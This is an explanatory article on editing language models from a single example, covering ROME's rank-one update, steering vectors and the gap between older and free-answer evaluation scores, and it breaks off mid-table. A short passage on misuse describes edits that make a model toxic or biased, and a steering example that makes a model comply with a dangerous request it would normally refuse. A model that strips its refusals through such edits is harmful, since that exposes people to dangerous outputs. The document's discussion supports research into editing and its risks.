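# Single-example model edits: whether they work as intended, and how easy editing tools change misuse risk

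## What it means to edit a model from one example

Model editing, or knowledge editing, is a family of techniques for changing one thing about a trained language model's output while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of one. At each step, it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it. Such models contain errors and go out of date, and editing is meant to correct a single error without the expense of training a new model. Since 2023, free toolkits have gathered many editing techniques behind one interface, and the developers of one toolkit, EasyEdit2, write that a user without much technical knowledge can change a model's behaviour by supplying one example.

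The distinction between a model's weights and its activations helps explain what such a change affects. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls them the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. A small modern model has around seven billion weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from a given prompt, and they last only until the computation ends. The weights are arranged in a sequence of a few dozen layers. Each layer combines the activations from the previous layer with its own weights to produce new activations, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next word.

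One can change either a model's weights or its activations. A weight edit permanently changes some of the weights, so it affects every later run of the model. The other method leaves the weights alone and adds something to the activations while the model runs, so the effect lasts only as long as one keeps adding it. Both methods need access to the inside of the model, so most of this research uses open-weight models, whose trained weights people can download and run themselves. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* uses the term in the same sense.

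Most people who want different behaviour from a model write a different prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *EasyEdit*, object that models do not consistently follow such instructions and that only so much text fits into a prompt. Developers more often use fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, commonly hundreds or thousands. This changes the model's weights, but it takes a lot of computing power, tends to overfit when there are few examples, and can damage the model's existing abilities. Editing is an attempt to make a lasting change with about as little effort as writing a prompt. Wang and colleagues describe it as altering behaviour "through one data point".

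Model editing overlaps with prompting and fine-tuning. The EasyEdit toolkit includes a method called IKE that only puts the new fact into the prompt, and another called FT-M that is ordinary fine-tuning confined to one layer and one target answer. These methods aim to make a small change from a small input and leave everything else untouched, but their mechanisms have little in common.

### What counts as one example

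A single-example edit is a change to a model's behaviour made from one demonstration. Researchers use the term for edits based on quite different kinds of input, and these differences affect how much to expect from the result.

A factual edit changes one statement that the model gives as fact. The example for such an edit is a prompt and its new answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test collection called QAEdit, with 19,249 examples taken from three public question-answering datasets. In one example, the prompt is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target is the correct answer, "Horacio Coppola". Mainstream editing methods also require the words that name the subject of the fact, here "Grete Stern". The original datasets did not mark these words, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify them.

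A behaviour edit changes how the model acts across many prompts, such as its tone or what it refuses to do. The example may be one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. For example, the owner of a shop whose model is curt with customers might take one message about a late parcel, write an apology with an offer to trace it as the preferred answer, and mark "Delays happen" as the rejected one. The owner wants the model to use the same manner when it answers new complaints, so this one example has to generalise much further than the one for Grete Stern. EasyEdit's documentation describes safety edits that use "usually an instance" to correct toxic behaviour, after which the model should withstand a range of malicious inputs. It also covers edits that change a model's personality through its opinions on particular topics.

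For steering, the example is a question with a wanted and an unwanted answer. *The EasyEdit2 Project*, the project page from ZJUNLP, the Zhejiang University group that develops both toolkits, uses the question "How do you feel now?" The AI is filled with joy in the wanted answer and has no feelings in the unwanted one. The software computes a steering vector from this pair, a list of numbers that it adds to the model's activations while the model runs. The steered model then answers questions about recent changes and its hobbies. The stated goal is to make the model respond emotionally without affecting its other responses.

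In that pair, the wanted answer is more cheerful than the unwanted one, asserts that the AI has feelings, and ends in an exclamation mark. A user might want any one of these features and dislike the others, and a single pair doesn't show which. A second pair, with a cheerful answer that makes no claim to feelings, would begin to separate them. Behaviour edits that change weights have the same problem. A factual edit mostly avoids it, because "Horacio Coppola" is all the user wants to see.

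### Four criteria and one marriage

Researchers judge edits mainly by reliability, generalisation, locality and portability. The Stern entry in QAEdit supplies test prompts for the first three. Yang and colleagues left out portability because, they argue, it concerns reasoning more than updating knowledge, so the portability prompts in this table are illustrations.

| Criterion | Test prompt | What counts as success |
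|---|---|---|
| Reliability | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generalisation | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | The same output as before the edit (reference answer: 1859) |
| Portability | Who was Horacio Coppola's wife? | Grete Stern |
| Portability | What is the birthplace of Grete Stern's husband? | Buenos Aires |

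Reliability is how often the edited model gives the intended output on the prompt used for the edit. The word has a broader meaning in ordinary speech and in the question of whether edits are "reliable", where it refers to how often edits do what the user intended. Generalisation is whether the change also appears on rephrased or related prompts where it should. Locality is whether outputs on unrelated prompts stay the same.

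Call the original model *f*, the edited model *f′*, the edit prompt *x* and the target *y*. The edit is reliable if *f′*(*x*) = *y*. Every edit also has a scope, the set of inputs whose right answer it affects. The output should change to fit the edit for inputs inside the scope, and *f′*(*z*) should equal *f*(*z*) for any input *z* outside it. Wang and colleagues' definition of locality therefore uses the original model's output as the standard, even if that output is wrong. A model that misdated the clock tower before the edit passes if it gives the same wrong date afterward.

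The clock tower question is an easy test because it is unrelated to photographers or marriage. An edit could leave the model's answer to it unchanged and still make the model name Coppola as the husband of every woman photographer of the 1930s. EasyEdit therefore offers stricter checks, including prompts that contain distracting material, questions about other attributes, and separate tasks such as commonsense reasoning.

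Portability is whether the model uses an edited fact correctly when reasoning to its consequences. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure because rephrasings tend to keep the subject's name and vary only the rest of the sentence, which makes them an easy test. The paper proposed testing an edit by replacing the subject with another name or description, reversing the relation, and asking for a conclusion one step away. For example, if Stern's husband was Coppola, then Coppola's wife was Stern, and a model that gives only one of these answers has learned to answer a question but not much about the two people. Asking where Stern's husband was born tests a conclusion one step away, because the model has to combine the new fact with something it had already learned about Coppola.

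Several scores are needed because a method can do very well on one and very badly on another. In Wang and colleagues' test on Llama 2, the method GRACE scored 99.22% on reliability but 0.43% on generalisation. It had changed the answer to one wording of each question and almost nothing else. IKE, which works through the prompt, scored 100% on reliability but 69.19% on locality, because the added text also influenced answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues also measured fluency, a statistic for how varied the generated text is, and the time and memory that an edit takes.

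Such percentages usually come from single-instance editing, in which the software makes one edit, tests the model, and restores the original weights before the next example. A score over 10,000 examples thus describes 10,000 separate models, each with one edit. Sequential editing keeps all the changes in a single model, which is harder to do well.

The criteria need more care for behaviour edits than the table suggests. It is easy to list questions that bear on Stern's marriage, but much less clear which situations "be polite to customers" should cover. For example, a softer tone in an unrelated legal summary could count as welcome generalisation or as a failure of locality.

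### EasyEdit and EasyEdit2

ZJUNLP launched the EasyEdit project in March 2023, according to EasyEdit's change log, and released a first numbered version that July. Previously, each editing method came with its own code and input format, so even specialists found comparing two of them laborious. EasyEdit runs them all with the same commands. An "Editor" component takes the user's prompt and target, a "Method" component applies the technique the user chose, and an "Evaluate" component computes the scores. Settings files hold suitable values for each combination of method and model.

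Wang and colleagues give sample code, about a dozen lines long, that changes a model's answer about who the US president is. ZJUNLP's web demo, *EasyEdit*, requires no code. It has one box for the prompt and one for the new answer, a choice of three methods, and controls for the number of training steps and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). A visitor can then try a rephrased question and an unrelated one.

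Editing a model from one example can require more than the example itself. A few methods, including the MEND method in that dozen-line sample, require someone to train a second network on a whole dataset of edits before the user supplies the single example. Editing also requires suitable hardware. By EasyEdit's figures, editing the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 takes 27 to 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, depending on the method, which is more than an ordinary home computer has.

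EasyEdit2 followed in April 2025 and is built around steering (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One module generates steering vectors from examples and another applies them to a running model. It also includes evaluation tools and a library of ready-made vectors, which users can pick from and merge without supplying any examples. The paper lists six things to steer: safety, sentiment, personality, reasoning pattern, factuality and language features (in one demonstration, the model answers an English question about the footballer Messi in Chinese). Using the tool again takes a few lines of code. An online demo has one tab for steering from examples and another for finding individual features inside the model and turning them up or down. A major upgrade in July 2026 unified the steering workflow and added support for newer models.

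According to Xu and colleagues, EasyEdit permanently alters the model, while EasyEdit2 intervenes only during the forward pass, the single run of computation from first layer to last, and leaves the underlying model unchanged. A user of EasyEdit2 can also set the strength of the effect, whereas a factual edit in EasyEdit is fixed. This description of EasyEdit is a little too simple, because IKE changes no weights and ZJUNLP describes the older toolkit as updating internal parameters "or introducing additional parameters". But it holds for the best-known weight-editing methods. Anyone who receives a copy of a model with edited weights also receives the edit, whereas a steering vector has no effect until someone loads it.

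### The claim, and the two questions in it

In the abstract of the EasyEdit2 paper, Xu and colleagues name ease of use as a main advantage. They write that "users do not need extensive technical knowledge" and that with "just a single example, they can effectively guide and adjust the model's responses". They add that this makes "precise control" accessible and efficient. The wording remained in the version that appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

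This is a claim about both the tool and its users. The project page shows that a person can run the software with one example. "Effectively" and "precise" are much stronger claims, and the paper's experiments do not test them with a single example, since each vector came from 2,000 training examples. The experiments also involve no novices; they compare steering methods by automatic scores. The paper's own advice to users is hard to square with the abstract. It warns that increasing a vector's strength does not consistently improve the outcome and may produce unstable behaviour, and it gives guidance on which layers to choose. A beginner can accept the default settings but needs some knowledge to recognise when they have failed.

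The first question about an edit is whether it does what the user meant, and one of the paper's showcase examples shows that this can be hard to judge. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger, the unsteered model reasons at length and correctly picks 9.8. The steered model's output, which the paper presents as a success in controlling the reasoning pattern, is far shorter as printed and ends by stating that the integers are equal. The edit worked if the user only wanted brevity, but it gave a worse result than before if the user wanted a brief, correct answer.

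The other question is who can now make such edits for harmful purposes. Wang and colleagues, who develop editing tools, warned in 2023 that malicious edits could make a model toxic or biased. The showcase safety example in the EasyEdit2 paper makes a model go along with a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. The relevant risk here is the marginal risk, meaning the harm that a tool makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

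Unreliable edits can still be useful to attackers. The shop owner needs the edit to work on complaints that have not arrived yet, without damaging anything else. Someone who wants a model to stop refusing may not care if it also gets the clock tower wrong, and can keep trying until an edit works.

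## How the methods turn one example into a change

An editing method takes one prompt and one answer, and must produce a change that also affects other prompts. How far the change spreads depends on the method as much as on the example. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the clearest case because its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

### A layer as a store of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built ROME to test an idea about where language models store facts. In each layer of such a model, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Meng and colleagues treat this second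 matrix, W, as a memory. Its input vector (a list of numbers) is a key, and its output vector is a value. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key identifies the building and the value carries what the model learned about it, including that it is in Seattle.

To find the layers that do this, the researchers used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They record every activation during a normal first run. In the second run, they add random noise to the subject's name, so the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". In the third run, they keep the same noise but restore one recorded activation and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

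They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, already got right. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. MLPs mattered more than attention at that position. Restoring MLP outputs across ten neighbouring layers raised the probability by 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

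There are exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where "Mitsubishi" mattered far more than "Electric". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the results of tracing and the results of editing, so a strong trace at one layer doesn't prove that it is the best layer to edit. In EasyEdit, Wang and colleagues choose layers partly from tracing evidence and partly by trying several and keeping those with higher success rates.

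### Writing one fact into the store

In the earlier edit, which makes a model name Horacio Coppola as Grete Stern's husband, ROME first finds the key for Stern, written k∗. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Grete Stern" and averages the keys at the last piece of her name, so that k∗ depends little on the words before her name.

Next, before changing any weights, the software searches for the value, v∗. This is an output vector that makes "Horacio Coppola" a likely answer when it replaces the layer's real output at that position. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Grete Stern is a", because the edit should change only what the model says about her marriage.

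The last step changes W into a new matrix W′ that gives v∗ for k∗ exactly, while disturbing the existing memories as little as possible. If the columns of a matrix K are the existing keys and the columns of V are their values, this means minimising the total squared error ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k∗ = v∗. The solution is

W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗), where r = v∗ − Wk∗.

The correction r is the value the user wants minus the value W now gives for Stern. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so aᵀb is a single number. For vectors of fixed length, that number is larger the more closely a and b point the same way. The matrix C = KKᵀ records which directions keys commonly point in, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Nobody can list every key in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activations that GPT-2 XL produced on Wikipedia text. The denominator scales the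 change so that the output for k∗ shifts by exactly r.

The old matrix W already fits the old memories as well as possible, so WC = VKᵀ. With the new constraint, the best matrix W′ satisfies W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector that enforces the constraint. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives W′ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Substituting this into W′k∗ = v∗ gives Λ = r / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

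The edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL. It is called "rank-one" because the change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

### A toy case with two numbers

The same formula shows what happens to every other key. For any key k, the output after the edit is

W′k = Wk + s(k)r, where s(k) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

Every key that passes through the layer thus receives some share s(k) of the same correction. Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, that W and C are both the identity matrix (which leaves a vector unchanged), and that k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1). Then r = (−1, 1), and each key's share is its first number.

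| Key | What it stands for | Output before | Output after | Share of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | The edit prompt | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | A paraphrase | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 80% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | An unrelated fact | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0.2) | 80% |
| (0, 1) | A fact whose key is at right angles to k∗ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |

The paraphrase should change and the unrelated fact should not, but both get 80% of the edit. Their keys are quite different, about 74 degrees apart, but the formula compares each key only with k∗, and both are 37 degrees from it. The overlap that makes the edit generalise to the paraphrase also makes it affect the unrelated fact, and nothing in the example indicates which of the two should change.

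Later layers process the output further, and the model's answer changes only if the correction outweighs the old answer's lead. A share of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the answer changes 80% of the time. An 80% correction might fix the paraphrase completely and leave the unrelated answer as it was, if the model was very sure of that answer. It might also change the unrelated answer and fail to fix the paraphrase.

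### Keys in real models

Whether this matters in practice depends on where real keys lie. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the general requirement that the overlap kᵀC⁻¹k∗ stay above some minimum for every rewording of the edited fact and below some maximum for every other fact. They measured overlaps in Llama 2 for 100 entries from CounterFact, a collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues assembled to test edits.

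Neither condition held. The original key scored 1.0, but rewording the subject's name generally brought the overlap below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. An edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica may therefore fail for "Republic of Slovenia". Putting 512 pieces of unrelated text around the prompt lowered the overlap less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. Some unrelated texts also had keys very close to an edited subject's. The nearest match for Michael Jordan was a passage of basketball statistics that broke off at the name "Kobe". It makes sense for a model to represent the two players in similar ways because they have a lot in common, but an edit to a fact about Jordan should not change one about Kobe Bryant.

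Facts about the same subject have even closer keys, because ROME computes the key from the subject's name, not the question. Stern's marriage and her birthplace share a key, so only the choice of v∗ keeps an edit to one from altering the other. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested this on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. When two edits concerned the same subject, their keys were almost identical, and the second edit undid the first far more often than when the subjects differed.

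The penalty on "Grete Stern is a" doesn't always protect the subject's other properties either. Meng and colleagues call this failure essence drift. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. A question about Horacio Coppola's wife uses Coppola's key, which the edit to Stern's key was not meant to affect. Meng and colleagues note that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. Yan and colleagues show that such an edit adds a new association to counteract the old one, which remains in the model, so a prompt that triggers too little of the correction can bring back the old answer.

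Other measurements agree with the toy case. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) treats the closeness of two keys as a sign that an edit to one fact will carry over to the other, whether or not the user wants it to. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) measured this leak in a model with a separate, addressable memory. Among facts stored in the same part of that memory as the edited fact, about 5% of those with the least similar activations also changed, compared with 21% and 50% in the next two bands of similarity. Randomly chosen unrelated facts hardly changed, so an edit can easily pass a test that uses unrelated questions, such as the one about the clock tower.

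The conflict may be unavoidable. Language models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another. Under that assumption, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that no edit of this kind can have both perfect generalisation and perfect locality.

### Protecting existing knowledge

ROME gives existing facts some protection, since C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which many existing keys point. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) goes further by taking the keys of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, finding directions that none of these keys uses, and confining the edit to those directions. If K₀ holds the protected keys, Δ is the proposed change and the matrix P projects it onto the unused directions, then ΔPK₀ = 0. The outputs for the protected facts therefore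 stay the same: (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

In the toy case, this could protect the unrelated fact at (0.8, −0.6). The only direction left for the edit is (0.6, 0.8), at right angles to the protected key. If the edit still has to give k∗ its full correction, it must make a larger change in that direction. The protected fact then gets none of the correction, but the paraphrase gets 160% of it. The edit also leaks to a fact that nobody had listed for protection, because the key at (0, 1), which the original edit left alone, now gets 133%. This calculation leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes.

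This looks worse in two dimensions than it is with real keys, which have thousands of dimensions and so leave far more room for a change that does little harm. But the guarantee covers only facts like those in the sample, and a paraphrase whose key lies entirely in protected directions gets no correction. The guarantee is also approximate, because hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if a measure of its use falls below 0.01.

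### Training on the example and training beforehand

Fine-tuning computes how wrong the model's answer is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Unlike ROME, it has no separate search for a key and a value. FT-M fine-tunes a single layer this way, and a similar method, FT-L, also limits how far any single weight can move.

The change still affects other inputs according to how much they overlap with the one used in training. For one piece of text, the adjustment to a weight matrix is again a column times a row. If u is the layer's input, δ describes how the error depends on the layer's output, and η is the step size, one step gives W′ = W − ηδuᵀ. The output for another input k changes by −ηδ(uᵀk), so outputs change most for inputs that resemble u. This is the toy calculation with C as the identity. Real prompts have many pieces and training takes many steps, so these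 changes accumulate, and the layer's inputs may also shift.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that overfitting to a single example harms both generalisation and locality. Limiting how much the weights can change trades one for the other. Meng and colleagues tested fine-tuning with and without this limit on GPT-2 XL, using CounterFact. They checked whether the new answer had become more probable than the old one on rephrased prompts, and whether the old answer was still more probable for similar subjects that shared it.

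| Method | Rephrased prompts that favour the new answer | Similar subjects that keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same with a limit on each weight | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME generalises more and leaks less than both versions, so methods don't all face the same trade-off. Making the change in the right place can improve both measures.

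MEND, Mitchell and colleagues' method, learns from other edits where to make the change. It starts from the adjustment that fine-tuning would make and passes it through small helper networks that improve it. The dataset for training these networks pairs each edit with a rephrased prompt and a randomly chosen unrelated one. At each step, the software makes an edit and tests the edited model on both extra prompts. It penalizes the networks if the rephrased prompt doesn't produce the new answer, and separately if the output on the unrelated prompt changes.

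After this training, which takes less than a day on one graphics processor, an edit takes about a tenth of a second.

### Memory beside the model and text in the prompt

Some methods leave the original weights alone and store the edit separately. GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), keeps a list of entries beside one layer. Each entry has a key (the activation that the edit prompt produced), a value trained to give the new answer, and a radius. For each new prompt, the software measures the distance between the prompt's activation and the nearest key. If the distance is within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the model runs as before.

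An edit applies within a ball around one point, and someone has to choose the ball's starting radius. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that a larger starting radius makes edits more general but interferes more with unrelated inputs. If a second edit with the same answer lands nearby, the ball grows to include it. If the answers differ, the software shrinks the first ball to make room. With only one edit, the radius stays where it started. GRACE's 0.43% generalisation in the EasyEdit test means nearly all the rephrased questions fell outside the ball.

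*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one layer's value matrix and trains only the copy on the edit. For each prompt, a router compares the outputs of the copy and the original, and uses the copy if they differ by more than a threshold. Training also includes irrelevant prompts, and makes the difference larger for the edit than for those prompts so that the threshold can separate them. In a test of single edits on Llama 2, WISE scored 0.98 for reliability, 0.92 for generalisation and 1.00 for locality. GRACE scored 0.36 for generalisation in the same test.

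*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the three kinds of demonstration that IKE adds to the prompt. "Copy" demonstrations give the new fact, "update" demonstrations apply it to a reworded question, and "retain" demonstrations show similar facts whose answers should not change. The software picks demonstrations that resemble the edit.

For an in-context edit, the prompt has to include examples of similar facts the model should leave alone, because the new fact on its own doesn't indicate which ones those are. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a selection rule that rewarded only the success of the edit and discarded every "retain" demonstration, the kind that shows a fact to leave alone. A rule that kept a balance of demonstrations still changed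 the target fact and also protected the unrelated one.

### Steering from one pair or many

A steering vector comes from a subtraction. Let a(positive) be the model's activation on the wanted text, at some chosen layer and position, and a(negative) its activation on the unwanted text. Then

v = a(positive) − a(negative),

and while the model runs, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with h + λv. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model the other way. The method relies on the hypothesis that models represent concepts such as cheerfulness as directions, so that moving along a direction strengthens the concept.

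Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, sets out the main versions. Activation Addition (ActAdd) uses exactly one pair and adds the vector at one position in the text. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) takes the average difference over N pairs,

v = (1/N) Σ [a(positiveᵢ) − a(negativeᵢ)],

and adds it at every position as the model writes.

Averaging matters because a single difference contains everything that separates the two texts, even the exclamation mark in the EasyEdit2 example. Suppose each pair's difference is g + eᵢ, where g is the direction the user wants and eᵢ is whatever else differs. With one pair, v includes all of e₁. If the eᵢ are independent and average to zero, their mean over N pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so 100 pairs reduce it to about a tenth.

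Averaging can't remove a feature that appears in every wanted answer. If every cheerful answer ends in an exclamation mark, the exclamation mark stays in v. Careful pairing helps. To steer a model towards German, Akar paired German questions and answers with their English counterparts, so the topic was the same on both sides and largely cancelled out. The number of pairs a vector needs has to be found by experiment.

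A steering vector also has no key, so h + λv adds the same vector whether the user is complaining about a parcel or asking for a legal summary. With a ROME edit, the size of the correction depends on how much the prompt's activations overlap with the key. The size of a steering vector's effect can still vary, because later layers respond differently to different activations. Unless the software has a rule for when to apply the vector, its intended scope is everything the model does.

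### What one example leaves open

Suppose a company doesn't want its model to give legal advice. It supplies one example, in which a user asks "Can my landlord evict me in winter?" and the model declines to answer. The example is consistent with a model that refuses only this exact question, one that refuses questions about eviction, one that refuses all legal questions, and one that refuses everything. Philosophers and statisticians call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one rule.

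If a model either refuses or answers each of eleven prompts, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible patterns of behavior. An example that settles one prompt leaves 1,024 patterns, which include every possible treatment of the other ten. The method's design and what the model learned before the edit determine which of these patterns the edited model follows.

| Method | What mainly decides which other prompts change | What it uses besides the user's example |
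|---|---|---|
| ROME | Overlap with the key for the subject's name | Activations from Wikipedia text |
| AlphaEdit | The same overlap, in directions that sampled facts leave free | Keys for 100,000 facts |
| FT-M | Overlap between activations during training | No other examples |
| MEND | What the helper networks learned | A dataset of edits, rephrasings and unrelated prompts |
| GRACE | Distance from the stored key | A radius set in advance |
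| WISE | The router's threshold | Irrelevant prompts |
| IKE | The model's reading of the demonstrations | A collection of demonstrations |
| Steering | Nothing, since the vector acts on every prompt | No other pairs for ActAdd, many for CAA |

Factual edits have this problem too, though usually in a milder form. One CounterFact entry pairs a prompt about what Frank Jakobsen plays with the answer "pastoral". In the underlying database, the word refers to pastoral music, but the prompt doesn't mention music. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote about Jakobsen's pastoral novels, and GPT-J described him grazing livestock in meadows. Both edits linked Jakobsen to the new word, but the example didn't show which sense was meant.

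If this argument is right, most methods should do well on the edit prompt and differ much more on other prompts. The EasyEdit results fit this prediction. GRACE and IKE both did very well on the edit prompt, but IKE's edits carried over to 99.98% of rephrased questions and GRACE's to almost none.

Extra information about scope should also help, even if the user still supplies only one example. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, argue that using a single edit sample limits how far an edit generalises, and that training on other edits helps it generalise further. When they added 512 examples from each of three test collections to MEND's training data, its generalisation on questions that need several steps of reasoning rose from 45% to 79% on GPT-2 XL, while its reliability fell slightly, from 98.5% to 96.0%. Their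 measure is generous, since it accepts any correct piece of text among the model's five most likely. Yan and colleagues got a similar gain for ROME by training a small add-on with rewordings of each subject's name. Success rose from 61% to 88% on rewordings in the training data, and from 63% to 76% on new ones.

By the same argument, behaviour edits should also be harder than factual edits, because a name marks where a factual edit applies, while no single key covers "legal advice". This difficulty applies to weight-editing methods for safety such as DINM, which has to turn an example of a refusal into a policy.

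Single-example edits may still work. Any finite set of examples leaves the rule underdetermined. A thousand refused legal questions are compatible with a model that answers the next one, yet fine-tuning on a thousand examples often works because models tend to generalise in ways that people find sensible. A trained model already represents topics such as law and eviction, so one example may be enough to select a rule that the model can already follow. The counting argument gives equal weight to all 1,024 patterns, but most of them are strange mixtures that no method is likely to produce. ROME scored 96.4% on rephrased prompts with one example per edit, with only a small loss on similar subjects.

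The impossibility theorem is similarly limited. It rules out achieving perfect generalisation and perfect locality together, but *The Deterministic Horizon* states explicitly that this doesn't make editing useless. Leakage can also be greatly reduced without any loss of generalisation. In the model with an addressable memory, editing one row changed the target fact every time and carried over to about 99% of the two-step questions that depended on it. Editing all 320 rows achieved no more, but it raised the rate of unwanted changes to neighbouring facts from 6–30% to 78–92%.

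## Tests of single factual edits

Most papers on editing methods report that factual edits almost always work. Researchers usually test edits on CounterFact and on ZsRE, a collection of questions about facts from Wikipedia. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed the usual procedure with Llama 2 and found success rates on ZsRE of 96.9% for ROME and 99.98% for FT-M. With the newer Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues report 98.6% for ROME on ZsRE and 99.5% on CounterFact. The EasyEdit paper reports a typical 99.22% for GRACE.

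These scores don't describe what a user would see when asking a question and letting the model write until it stops. Yang and colleagues, who built the QAEdit collection, tested edits that way. They took the 12,715 QAEdit questions that Llama-2-7b-chat got wrong and used EasyEdit to correct its answers one at a time with six methods, starting from the original model for each edit. On average, the edited models answered correctly 38.5% of the time.

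| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | WISE | GRACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older evaluation | 100% | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Free answers | 61.1% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 38.5% |

The six methods average 96.8% on these questions under the older evaluation and 38.5% under the paper's own. Because only the way of testing differs, the comparison is more informative than the abstract suggests when it calls the 96.8% "previously reported".

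QAEdit isn't unusually hard, either. Averaged over Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, reliability fell from about 96% to 43.8% on ZsRE, 55.7% on CounterFact and 38.9% on QAEdit. Success on rephrased QAEdit questions fell from 77.9% to 35.1%. Some combinations still did well, such as FT-M (91.6%) and ROME (87.7%) on CounterFact with Llama-3-8b, perhaps because CounterFact's answers are short and leave fewer chances for error.

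### How a wrong answer scores three out of five

Yang and colleagues use the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy" to illustrate the problem. The right answer is BC Jean and Toby Gad, but an edited model answers "Beyoncé is the writer" when it writes freely. The older evaluation gives the same model three points out of five.

| Words the test supplies | Model's next word | Correct next word | Point |
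|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Beyoncé | BC | 0 |
| BC | Jean | Jean | 1 |
| BC Jean | is | and | 0 |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | 1 |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | 1 |

This test uses teacher forcing, which means that at each step it replaces what the model wrote with the correct answer so far. Training does this to keep one early mistake from spoiling the rest of the sentence, but a user has no correct answer to supply. The first word of the answer is the one that matters, but "Gad" counts just as much, even though it is easy to guess after "BC Jean and Toby".

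The older evaluation also overstates success by giving credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each word of a five-word answer right when given the correct preceding words. Its average score under the older evaluation is 90%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Teacher forcing can't give a wrong answer full marks, though, because the models in this study always choose the most likely next word. If a model gets every word right when the test supplies the earlier ones, it would also write those words unaided, since each correct word it writes leaves it with the same text the test would have supplied. FT-M scored 100% both with and without teacher forcing when the researchers asked the question alone and checked only as many words as the correct answer has.

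The two remaining choices that raise the scores are in the older evaluation's prompt and scoring. The prompt contains only the question, worded exactly as in the edit, and the scoring ignores anything the model writes beyond the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues' procedure, WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding), puts a short instruction before the question, lets the model write until a normal stopping point, such as a full stop, and uses GPT-4o-mini to mark the result right or wrong.

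They tested these choices separately on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. Each row in the table below keeps the changes from the rows above and adds one more.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older evaluation | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
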